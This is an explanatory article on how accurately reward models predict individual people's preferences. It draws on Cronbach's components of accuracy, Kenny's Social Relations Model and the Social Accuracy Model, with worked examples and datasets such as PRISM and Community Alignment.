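# How accurately reward models predict individual people's judgments, and what that accuracy consists of

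## What a reward model predicts and why one accuracy score is not enough

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on records of human choices. For each record, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to give that response the higher number. The developers then use the trained model's numbers to train the assistant or to select among its outputs.

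People disagree about which responses are better, and a reward model may rank two responses as a given person does for several reasons. Nearly everyone may rank them that way, people of that person's age or country may tend to, or the model may have learned something about that person in particular. The usual accuracy score does not distinguish between these cases.

### Learning from pairs

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF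 is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Another part uses problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, for instance in tone or level of detail, where people's tastes differ.

The usual reward model starts out as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assigns each response a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

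P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other response, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

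A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N selection, an assistant writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, the score is the reward used to train the assistant. In both cases the score is a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimize such a proxy.

The standard test of a reward model is held-out pairwise accuracy. Researchers set some pairs aside before training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the person chose:

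accuracy = (held-out pairs where r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all held-out pairs)

Random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the lead, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The choice of test data also matters. Researchers can hold out some pairs from people who also appear in the training data, or every pair from people who don't. Only in the first case could the model have learned something during training about the particular people it is tested on.

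### Shared models, personal models and digital twins

A shared reward model gives a response the same score for every user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, illustrate this limitation with one user who prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. Training on both choices makes the two replies' scores nearly equal, which suits neither user. If one reply still scores slightly higher, the model predicts only one user's preference correctly. More training can't change this, because the model's input contains nothing that distinguishes the two users.

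A personal reward model also takes in information about the user, such as earlier choices or a written profile. One common design, which Lee and colleagues build on, uses a small set of scoring functions shared by all users. One function might track formality and another conciseness. Each user has their own weights for these functions, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum. The two users above could then receive opposite rankings because their weights differ. But a reward model is called personal because of its inputs, so it can take in a long user history and still rank responses the same way for everybody.

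Researchers call a third kind of predictor a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin as a predictor that draws on one individual's real answers and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. In practice, it is usually a language model with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. A twin outputs an answer to a question, whereas a reward model outputs a score for somebody else's text. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people each answered 500 questions over three waves. Researchers withhold 88 of the questions and test how well a twin predicts those answers from the rest. Twins and personal reward models come from different research communities, but in both cases a good prediction for one person may just be a good prediction for anyone.

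### Two records of who preferred what

To investigate that doubt, researchers need data that link each choice to the person who made it. Many preference datasets lack this link. Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, contains about 169,000 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't show which choices came from the same annotator. Two public datasets do link choices to individual annotators.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI model, then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four language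 models from a pool of 21 replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to rate each time the participant wrote a new prompt. To train a reward model on these ratings, researchers treat the higher-rated of two replies as the chosen one.

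Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) built the second dataset, Community Alignment, to address a problem they saw in the first. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they argue that the replies on offer limit what people's choices can reveal. Someone who wants a mamey can't show it by choosing between an apple and a banana. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, they compared the values people preferred in replies with the values that 21 language models expressed by default. In English, the models' replies fitted only 41% of people's preferences. For Community Alignment, they therefore had a model write three deliberately different replies to each opening prompt and added one ordinary reply. Annotators picked the best of the four, and the conversation continued for two to four turns. Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and the rest came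 from a fixed list so that many people would judge the same replies.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Size | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated replies | 233,319 comparisons |
| Judgment | Slider rating of each reply | Choice of one reply out of four |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
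| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM has the richer profiles and the more contentious topics. Community Alignment has more choices from each person, and it has the overlap.

### High accuracy with no information about the user

Suppose ten people compare two replies, A and B. Eight prefer A and two prefer B. A shared reward model that scores A higher is right about eight of the ten people, an accuracy of 80%, without any information about them as individuals. A personal reward model that predicts B for four people, the two who prefer B and two who prefer A, is also 80% accurate. An accuracy leaderboard would give both models the same score, although only the personal model correctly identified the people who prefer B.

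How accurate a model can be in this way depends on how much people agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Different patterns of opinion could produce that figure. If every pair split the experts about 83 to 17, two experts drawn at random would agree about 71% of the time, and a model that always picked the more popular report would be right 83% of the time. If the experts were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the same model would be right about 71% of the time. So a model that had no information about the individual experts, but always identified the more popular report, could score anywhere between 71% and 83%. Agreement was higher, at 78.1%, in *PrivacyAlign* (2026),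 where annotators compared the responses of AI agents handling private information.

It is surprisingly hard to build a test of personal preference that a reward model can't do well on without information about the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. Without the user's profile or list, the best reward model still picked the response written to satisfy the list for 72% to 76% of the questions, depending on the topic. When given the list, the same model scored 98% to 99%.

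Ma and colleagues' explanation for the first result is that much of what an individual user wants is what most people want. One user's list, for example, included communication with a supervisor, which is ordinary professional advice. Their human ratings are consistent with this, since annotators also scored the rejected responses lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The annotators may have marked a response down for missing what the user wanted, or it may have been a bit worse for anyone. A shared reward model could use the difference in either case. Shared preferences may also explain accuracy on real choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that on PRISM and Community Alignment, the part of the reward common to all users accounted for essentially all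 of the model's accuracy.

If predictions rely on what people have in common, they should fail most often for people who have less in common with the rest. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of people's ratings of texts, for example for politeness or hate speech. The algorithms made larger errors on people whose ratings differed more often from other people's ratings of the same texts. Having fewer ratings from a person did not make the errors significantly larger. This fits the idea that much of the accuracy comes from predicting the average rating, but it doesn't prove it, because people who often disagree with others may also be less consistent in their own ratings, and so harder to predict.

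Digital twins show the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many of the models had a low average error while predicting scores close to the average person's. Most people are near the middle on most traits, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off, but it doesn't identify who is unusually anxious or outgoing.

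### The average, the group and the individual

Accuracy in predicting people's judgments can therefore come from three sources, and we need a few terms to distinguish them. An item is what people judge, such as a survey question, an artwork or a response to a prompt. The item mean is the average human judgment of an item. A person's deviation is their judgment minus the item mean.

Average accuracy is how well predictions match the item means. A shared reward model can score high on this measure, which doesn't compare its predictions with individual people's judgments.

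Distinctive accuracy is how well predictions match the ways a person's judgments deviate from the average. Measuring it requires first subtracting the average from both the predictions and the judgments. Otherwise, accuracy in predicting the average could be mistaken for knowledge of the person. In the ten-person case, the personal model has some distinctive accuracy, but the shared model has none because it predicts the same thing for everyone.

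But suppose that the four people for whom the personal model predicted B are the only ones over 65. A rule that assigns B to everyone over 65 would make exactly the same predictions. Group-based accuracy is the part of distinctive accuracy that comes from knowing the averages of a person's demographic or cultural group. Measuring it requires a further comparison with a predictor that has only the group label. *Synthetic Personalities* reports such a comparison for twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a general social survey, the twins reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83, against 0.74 for a version with only demographic information. The interviews account for the difference of 0.09. Some of the 0.74 reflects demographics, and some reflects answers that most Americans would give anyway. Separating the two would require a third predictor with no information about the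 person.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach drew distinctions of this kind in 1955 for people's judgments of other people. Whether they can be applied to reward models depends partly on the data, because an item mean requires several people's judgments of the same item. Community Alignment has these for 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own prompts and rated their own set of replies, so there is no item mean to subtract, and a model has to estimate what other people would have thought of a reply.

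## Cronbach's four components of accuracy

In the early 1950s, psychologists often used the same procedure to measure how well one person understands another. Two people each described themselves on a personality questionnaire. One of them, the judge, then filled in the questionnaire again, answering as they thought the other person had. The researchers added up the differences between these predictions and the other person's answers. They took a small total as a sign of "empathy", "social sensitivity" or "diagnostic competence", depending on what they were studying.

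The totals were unreliable. People who scored well on one set of predictions often did not score well on another. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a 1954 technical report that became a journal article the following year, Cronbach proposed that this happens because a judge can reach a small total in several unrelated ways, and the total doesn't show which.

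Chowdhry and Newcomb asked members of groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders made smaller errors than other members. Leaders may have known better which statements were popular, or they may only have given percentages in the right general range. Lorge and Diamond had judges estimate how many people would pass each item on an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated .73 with the true figures and the poorest judges' .56. When the judges were then told how hard a few of the items were, the correlations rose to .77 and .73, so most of the gap in skill had come from the poorest judges lacking a reference point.

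Dymond had reported that good judges were also easy for other people to judge. Cronbach pointed out that this could happen among people who had never met. If someone uses the answer scale in a typical way, their predictions start out close to other people's answers, and other people's predictions start out close to that person's answers.

### Splitting the squared error

Cronbach's method applies to reward models if we treat the model as the judge, users as the people judged, and responses as the questions. Suppose three users each give three responses a score out of ten.

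| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | User's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| User 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| User 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Item mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Every rating in the table is the sum of four numbers, m + p + q + s. Here m is the mean of all nine ratings, which is 5, p is the user's mean rating minus m, q is the response's mean rating minus m, and s is the remainder. User 1's rating of Response 1 is 9 = 5 + 1 + 2 + 1. User 1 is a generous rater (p = 1), Response 1 is popular (q = 2), and User 1 likes it one point more than we would expect from those two facts (s = 1).

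We can split a table of predictions in the same way and use capital letters for its parts. The error on one rating is

prediction − rating = (M − m) + (P − p) + (Q − q) + (S − s)

Now square this and average over all nine ratings. Squaring produces products of different brackets, such as (P − p)(Q − q), but these average out to zero, because the p's sum to zero over users, the q's sum to zero over responses, and the s's sum to zero in every row and every column. Only the squares remain:

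mean squared error = (M − m)² + average of (P − p)² + average of (Q − q)² + average of (S − s)²

Cronbach's split is the same, except that he summed the errors over questions, whereas this formula averages them, so his figures are larger by a factor equal to the number of questions. He called the first term elevation. It is large when the predictions are too high or too low overall. Cronbach thought it partly reflected how a judge interprets the words on the answer scale, and he didn't expect to learn much from studying it.

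The term in P and p is differential elevation, the error in predicting who gives high ratings in general and who gives low ones. The term in Q and q is "stereotype accuracy", the error in predicting which items people in general rate highly. It corresponds to average accuracy. The phrase is also commonly used for the accuracy of beliefs about social groups, which is unrelated. The term in S and s is differential accuracy, the error in predicting who rates a particular item unusually high or low, after allowing for how generous the person is and how popular the item is. Despite the names, all four components are amounts of error, so a judge with perfect "stereotype accuracy" scores zero on it.

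### A model without information about individuals can win

Model A predicts the item means, 7, 5 and 3, for every user, which is the best a shared reward model can do on these data. Model B has each user's exact deviations from the item means but not the item means themselves, so it adds each deviation to the overall mean of 5. For User 1, whose deviations are +2, 0 and +1, it predicts 7, 5 and 6. It predicts 4, 6 and 5 for User 2, and 4 for all three items for User 3.

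| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Stereotype accuracy" | 0 | 2.67 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.44 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.11 | 2.67 |
| Correlation with all nine ratings | .84 | .54 |

Model A has less than half Model B's error and a much higher correlation with the ratings, although it treats all three users as the same person. It does better because differences between the item means account for 71% of the variance in the nine ratings. If the item means had been closer together, at 5.5, 5 and 4.5, with every user's deviations unchanged, Model B's error would have dropped to 0.17 while Model A's stayed at 1.11. So a model like A scores better than one like B when the test set mixes obviously good and obviously bad responses, but the same models can swap places when the responses are similar in quality.

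### Spread and correlation

Each component other than elevation compares two sets of numbers that both average zero, and this lets us split it again. For "stereotype accuracy",

average of (Q − q)² = SD(Q)² + SD(q)² − 2 × SD(Q) × SD(q) × r

Here SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and r is the correlation between the predicted and actual item effects. SD(q) depends on how much the real item means vary, which the judge can't influence. SD(Q) depends on how different the judge expects the items to be, and r depends on how well the pattern of those expected differences matches the real one. The same formula applies to differential elevation, with users in place of items. For differential accuracy, Cronbach applied it to one question at a time, which gives a separate correlation for each question. A judge's performance therefore has seven aspects: elevation, plus a spread and a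 correlation for each of the other three components.

A judge can have a perfect correlation and still predict badly. Suppose a model predicts 9, 5 and 1 for everyone in the three-user example. It puts the responses in the right order and proportions (r = 1), but makes the differences between them twice as large as they are. Its "stereotype accuracy" error is 2.67, the same as that of Model B, which has no information about the responses.

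Cronbach found a case of this in data from Cornell University. Eight applicants for jobs as interviewers had interviewed one another. After each interview they answered questions on a four-point scale, such as how much at ease they had felt, and predicted their partner's answers. One applicant's predictions of the item means correlated .92 with the actual means, but his predicted means had a standard deviation of .76, when the actual figure was .44. The formula gives an error of about 0.16 per question. If he had predicted the same mean for every question, the error would have been 0.19, so knowing the pattern so well reduced his error only slightly.

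Applicants' differential accuracy scores in the Cornell data were fairly consistent from question to question, with a reliability of .73. When Cronbach separated the two terms, the spread of an applicant's predictions had a reliability of .79 and the correlation only .18. The applicants differed consistently in how varied they assumed people to be, but showed almost no consistent difference in whether they were right about who was who. The consistently poor judges were those who predicted large differences between people on the basis of weak guesses, and Cronbach concluded that a judge should differentiate less when their correlation is low. He acknowledged that eight people answering eight questions can't establish much, but the example gives reason to doubt that a reliable accuracy score is evidence of insight.

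Cronbach also suggested that some errors about individuals come from judges' beliefs about which answers go together, which he called an implicit theory of personality. One of the Cornell applicants predicted that the people who expressed their feelings most openly would be the least at ease, but in the group's own answers, openness and ease went together. A judge with this belief could correctly sense that someone was open and therefore get their ease wrong. Crow had found something similar when judges predicted two vocabulary test results for each of ten patients. The judges tended to expect the two results to match. For five patients, the judges who were more accurate about one result were also more accurate about the other, but for two patients they were less accurate about the other.

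### Many judges and many people

Cronbach's split takes one judge at a time. The psychologist David Kenny later developed the Social Relations Model for data in which many people judge many others, ideally in a round-robin design, where everyone in a group judges everyone else. As Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, sets it out, a judgment is the sum of four parts:

judgment = overall average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect

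The perceiver is the person judging and the target is the person judged. The perceiver effect is how favourably this perceiver judges people in general, and the target effect is how favourably people in general judge this target. The relationship effect is the perceiver's particular view of this target, which remains after the other two effects are removed.

If we treat the three users as perceivers and the responses as targets, this is the same arithmetic that split User 1's rating of 9 into 5 + 1 + 2 + 1. Kenny calls the share of variance due to targets consensus, the share due to perceivers assimilation, and the share due to relationships uniqueness. If the nine ratings were the whole population, these shares would be about 71%, 18% and 12%. But because each user rated each response only once, the 12% mixes a user's real taste for a response with noise, the part that would change if they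 rated it again.

The Social Relations Model also allows for people who behave differently with different partners. Kenny distinguishes generalized accuracy, or how well people's view of a target matches the target's average behavior, from dyadic accuracy, or how well one perceiver's particular view of a target matches the target's behavior with that perceiver. A man may be right that his colleague is quieter than most people and also right that she talks more with him. The questionnaire studies could not detect this difference because each target had described themselves only once.

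### The Social Accuracy Model

In 2010 Jeremy Biesanz combined Cronbach's components with Kenny's perceivers and targets in the Social Accuracy Model. It replaces the sum of squared errors with a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, used it for first impressions among 547 students who met in pairs for two or three minutes. In simplified form it is

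perceiver's rating of a target on an item = b₀ + b₁ × (item mean) + b₂ × (target's deviation from the item mean) + error

An item here is a statement about a personality trait, such as being outgoing. The item mean is the average of all targets' self-ratings for that item, and the deviation is how far a target's self-rating is above or below that average. For some of their analyses, Tissera and colleagues averaged self-ratings with ratings from friends and relatives, since people aren't always right about themselves.

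The weight b₁ measures average accuracy, which psychologists call normative accuracy, and b₂ measures distinctive accuracy. If b₂ is 0.5, a target who is two points more outgoing than average receives a rating one point higher than an average person would. With users as targets, Model A has a b₁ of 1 and a b₂ of 0, and Model B has the reverse. The regression shows this difference, which a single score would reduce to a ranking.

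A high b₁ is hard to interpret. Tissera and colleagues give the example of a perceiver, Paige, who correctly rates a target, Tyler, as more outgoing than careless. She may have noticed this about Tyler, or she may have relied on the fact that most people are more outgoing than careless. The average profile is also flattering, so a perceiver who merely thinks well of everybody will tend to match it. Distinctive accuracy is much harder to achieve by knowing what most people are like or by thinking well of everybody, and perceivers usually show less of it.

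Distinctive accuracy resembles Cronbach's differential accuracy but is broader, because the regression removes the item mean but not the person's own mean. Suppose a third model for the three users has correct item means and correct information about how generous each user is, but no other information about them. It predicts 8, 6 and 4 for User 1, the item means for User 2, and 6, 4 and 2 for User 3. Its b₂ is 0.6, so it has substantial distinctive accuracy. Its error on Cronbach's differential accuracy is 0.44, no better than Model A's, because Cronbach's method counts all its information about users under differential elevation. To make the two measures equivalent, a researcher would first have to subtract each person's own mean.

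The weight b₂ also combines correlation and spread, which Cronbach had separated. A regression weight equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If a judge's predicted deviations correlate .4 with the real ones and vary as much as they do, b₂ is 0.4. It is also 0.4 for a judge whose predicted deviations correlate .2 with the real ones and vary twice as much. The second judge makes far larger errors, but only the separate spread and correlation terms show the difference.

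### Good judges and people who are easy to judge

In the full Social Accuracy Model, b₁ and b₂ can vary between perceivers and between targets. Perceptive accuracy is how accurately a particular perceiver judges people in general, and expressive accuracy is how accurately people in general judge a particular target. Psychologists call someone high in perceptive accuracy a good judge and someone high in expressive accuracy a good target. Both kinds of accuracy can have a normative and a distinctive part, so a woman might be a good judge because she knows what the average person is like, because she notices what is unusual about each person she meets, or both.

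Earlier research suggested that good judges of personality hardly exist, or at least that people differ too little in how accurately they judge others for it to matter. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) tested a possible reason in four large samples. A judge can only use the signs of personality that a target gives off, so a good judge should have little advantage with a target who reveals nothing. Consistent with this, good judges were more accurate than others when judging good targets, meaning people who reveal more of their personality.

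It is less clear what good targets do differently. Latif, Human and colleagues (2021), in *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, showed 94 perceivers short interview clips of 105 targets, with 10 to 16 perceivers for each target. They tracked each target's head and body movements and calculated how closely the two moved together from moment to moment. Perceivers were more accurate about targets whose head and body coordination varied more, though mainly on visible traits such as being energetic. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

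For reward models, expressive accuracy would be how well different models predict a given user. Lowmanstone and colleagues' finding about people who often disagree with others is close to this, but it concerns total error. Such people could still be good targets for distinctive accuracy if they differed from the average in ways regular enough for a model to learn.

### What strangers learn from a dating profile

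In *Who Did I Swipe On?*, Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025) applied the Social Accuracy Model to online dating. They collected real profiles from 180 daters aged 18 to 30, mostly from Tinder, Bumble and Hinge. The daters rated their own personalities on a ten-item questionnaire with a seven-point scale, then filled it in again to describe how they wanted people who saw their profile to think of them. Each of 196 single people then viewed 30 of the profiles, rated each dater's personality on the same items and said whether they would accept the match.

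The weight on the average profile was 0.44. The weight on daters' deviations from it was only 0.04, though statistically distinguishable from zero. A dater who was two points more anxious than average, by their own account, therefore came across as less than a tenth of a point more anxious. The weight on deviations varied between daters, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If these weights follow a bell curve, as they appeared to, the weight was below zero for about a third of daters, meaning that strangers' impressions tended slightly in the opposite direction from the daters' own descriptions. Differences between judges were so small that Jiwa and colleagues left them out of the model.

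A judge could have reached much of that 0.44 without opening a profile, because most people describe themselves as more kind than cruel, and a judge who assumes this will match most daters' self-descriptions. Jiwa and colleagues give this as their reason for basing their conclusions on the distinctive weight.

That weight depends on what daters choose to show as well as on how perceptive the judges are. In a regression that included both daters' self-descriptions and their desired impressions, the desired impression had a weight of 0.07 and the self-description 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. The judges picked up little about individuals, and it was mostly what those individuals had wanted them to see. Judges were also somewhat less likely to accept the daters they had judged more accurately.

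### Whether the components mean anything

One objection is that the components are statistical artefacts without psychological meaning. The algebra will split any table of predictions into four parts, even a table of random numbers, so the split is no evidence that people have four corresponding abilities.

Kenny and colleagues replied in 2006 with an example of two judges who have equal total error. We can construct a similar case with the three users. Model A's mean squared error is 1.11. Suppose another model's predictions of the nine ratings are all exactly 1.054 points too high. Its mean squared error is also 1.11, all of it elevation. Subtracting 1.054 from each prediction would make this model perfect, but no constant would help Model A, which needs information about the users. The two models therefore need different fixes, whatever we think about the psychology of judges.

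Further evidence is needed to show that a component reflects a human ability, and some exists. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* found that people who were better at recognising emotions also had higher distinctive accuracy, with a correlation of around .50 after correction for measurement error. Their overall accuracy, which includes the average person's profile, had only a small and non-significant correlation with emotion recognition, though correction raised it somewhat. If distinctive accuracy were only a by-product of the arithmetic, it's hard to see why it would correlate with a separate test of emotion recognition. Results like the .18 from Cornell point the other way, because the correlation term was barely consistent from one question to the next. The case for a human trait is therefore stronger for some components than for others. A developer comparing reward models doesn't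 need to settle this question and only needs to find out which information a model lacks.

Lee Jussim makes a milder objection in the book chapter *Accuracy*. He finds the components useful and illustrates them with an example: he correctly predicted that the baseball player Mike Piazza would hit a home run with the bases loaded, which would be less impressive if he predicted home runs for everybody. But he rejects the claim that researchers must always separate the components before they can study accuracy. He points out that successful research programmes have done without them, and that a simple correlation between judgments and the truth removes many of the artefacts Cronbach worried about.

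This is true of elevation, since adding a constant to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, but it isn't true of the item means. Over all nine ratings, the correlation was .84 for Model A and .54 for Model B, even though Model A had no information about any user. To find out whether a model can distinguish between users, a researcher would have to calculate the correlation separately for each response, across the users who rated it. Model B's correlation is then 1, and Model A's is undefined because its predictions for a given response never vary.

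## What the components become when people choose between two responses

Cronbach's components describe errors in predicting ratings, but reward models usually learn from choices. To find out which components matter for choices, we can start from the four parts of a rating in the three-user example and give them names. A user's score for a response, whether or not anybody asks for it as a number, is

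score = grand mean + person effect + item effect + person-by-item effect

The person effect is the user's generosity (p), the item effect is the response's popularity (q), and the person-by-item effect is the remainder (s), which in a single judgment includes noise.

### What cancels in a comparison

A user's choice between responses A and B depends on the difference between their scores. The grand mean and the person effect are the same in both scores, so they cancel:

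score(A) − score(B) = (item effect of A − item effect of B) + (person-by-item effect of A − person-by-item effect of B)

User 1 rated Response 1 at 9 and Response 2 at 5. Of the 4-point difference, 2 points come from Response 1 being more popular and 2 from User 1's own taste. User 1's generosity added a point to both ratings, so it doesn't affect the difference. We therefore can't tell generous raters from harsh ones using pairwise data, however much there is, and a reward model judged on choices can't lose accuracy through elevation or differential elevation.

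This changes which models count as personal. The model with correct item means and correct information about each user's generosity had a distinctive weight of 0.6. For each user, its predictions differ from Model A's only by a constant, so the two models are indistinguishable on pairwise data, and its distinctive accuracy doesn't help predict which response a user will choose.

When a user chooses between two replies to the same prompt, both the user's general generosity and their attitude to replies to that particular prompt cancel out. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, points out that subtracting a separate constant for each combination of user and prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a user might enjoy any reply to a question about cooking and resent any reply to a question about tax, but their choices between replies to the same prompt would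 not reveal this.

One user's scores therefore can't be compared directly with another's. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that a personal reward model learned scores on very different scales for different users, which causes problems when developers train one system on all of them. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data, so every user's scores lie between 0 and 1.

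### Differences that never change an order

Each of the three users can compare three pairs of responses, which gives nine comparisons. User 2 rated Responses 1 and 2 equally, so eight comparisons have a preferred response. Model A, which has no information about individual users, orders all eight correctly. User 1 prefers Response 1 to Response 2 by 4 points and User 3 by only 2, but pairwise accuracy ignores how strong a preference is. Model B has every user's exact deviations but not the item means, and it orders three of the eight correctly. A model with both the deviations and the item means would predict all nine ratings perfectly, but its pairwise accuracy would only equal Model A's.

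A user's taste reverses a choice only if it favors the less popular response by more points than popularity favors the other one. For User 2, popularity favors Response 1 by 2 points and taste favors Response 2 by 2 points, so the two responses tie. Suppose the item means were 5.5, 5 and 4.5 instead of 7, 5 and 3, with everyone's deviations unchanged. User 2 would prefer Response 2 to Response 1 by 1.5 points, and User 1 would prefer Response 3 to Response 2 by half a point. There would again be eight untied comparisons, but Model A would get only six right. This change in popularity alone would raise the most that personal information could add to accuracy from zero to 25 percentage points.

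So a small gain from personalization may reflect the test pairs more than the users or the model. Researchers can make reversals more common by choosing responses that are similarly popular or that differ in ways that divide people. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach for Community Alignment. When language models wrote four replies in the ordinary way, at least one reply expressed traditional values 15% of the time, averaged across models, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for replies representing diverse values.

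### The ceiling of a shared reward model

How high can a model score without any information about the user? Take one pair, and suppose a share x of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. A shared reward model that ranks A higher is right for x of the users, and one that ranks B higher is right for 1 − x. The best a shared model can do on this pair is the larger of the two shares, and its ceiling on a whole test is the average of these larger shares:

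ceiling = average over pairs of max(x, 1 − x)

Suppose a test has equal numbers of pairs that split users 95/5, 70/30 and 50/50.

| Split of users | Best shared accuracy | Left for personal information |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 95% | 5 points |
| 70/30 | 70% | 30 points |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50 points |
| All pairs | 71.7% | 28.3 points |

A shared reward model that scores 70% on this test is close to the 71.7% ceiling for shared models. Any model that reliably scores above that ceiling must be using information about users. A lower score doesn't show whether a model uses such information, because a personal model can gain accuracy on some users and lose it on others. The last column assumes that people would make the same choice again. Where they wouldn't, personalization can add less than 28.3 points.

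*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and a randomly drawn user then rewards the player if that user likes the pick. Without seeing the user first, the player does best by always picking the more popular response. Seeing the user first can raise the expected reward but never lowers it. In the paper's example, users split 51/49 between the two responses, so always picking the more popular one leaves 49% of them unhappy.

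The ceiling depends on how many people prefer each response, not on the item means. Suppose one user rates A at 9 and B at 4, and two users rate A at 5 and B at 6. A has the higher mean, 6.3 against 5.3, but most users prefer B. A model with perfect "stereotype accuracy" would be right about one user in three, whereas the best shared model would be right about two. Training on choices pushes a reward model towards the majority preference. If a share x of people choose A, and the model can set A's lead over B freely, the loss is lowest when that lead equals the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). This is 2.9 for a 95/5 split and 0.8 for a 70/30 split. A large lead therefore indicates that a large share of people prefer the response, even if each of them prefers it only slightly.

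Sometimes no shared reward model can reach the ceiling. Suppose one user ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula gives a ceiling of two-thirds, or six of the nine choices. But a single score can't place A above B, B above C and C above A, so it must go against at least one majority, and it predicts at most five choices correctly. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) discusses models that drop the single score and estimate a preference for each pair directly, so they can represent such cycles. These models need more data. In a toy example where people's preferences did fit a single score, the bound on the direct method's error was larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of responses, because the method learned each pair separately instead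 of pooling all the data about each response. A personal reward model avoids this particular cycle because each user's own ranking is consistent.

Estimating the ceiling from real data is harder than the formula makes it look. If only one person judges each pair, the larger share is always 100%, however much people differ. PRISM has this problem, and so does Personalized RewardBench, where each pair belongs to one user. Ma and colleagues found no stylistic shortcuts in their pairs, but the design doesn't limit how high a shared model can score. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this in the artificial data they built to test their method by having all the simulated users judge the same pool of responses. If each user had judged responses written for that user, a shared model could have succeeded by recognizing responses written to please someone.

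Even ten judges per pair give a ceiling that is too high. If the population splits 50/50, ten people drawn at random usually won't split evenly, and the larger share among them averages 62%. The effective number of judges per pair is lower in Community Alignment because annotators picked one reply out of four, so someone who picked C has not said whether they prefer A or B. Annotators also judged the same replies only in the first turn of a conversation, since they wrote their own prompts after that.

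### Benchmarks that keep only agreement

If every annotator in a benchmark prefers the same response in each pair, the larger share is always 100%. A shared reward model can then predict every choice correctly, so a personal one can at best match it. Such a benchmark can't measure distinctive accuracy, because there are no differences between annotators to predict.

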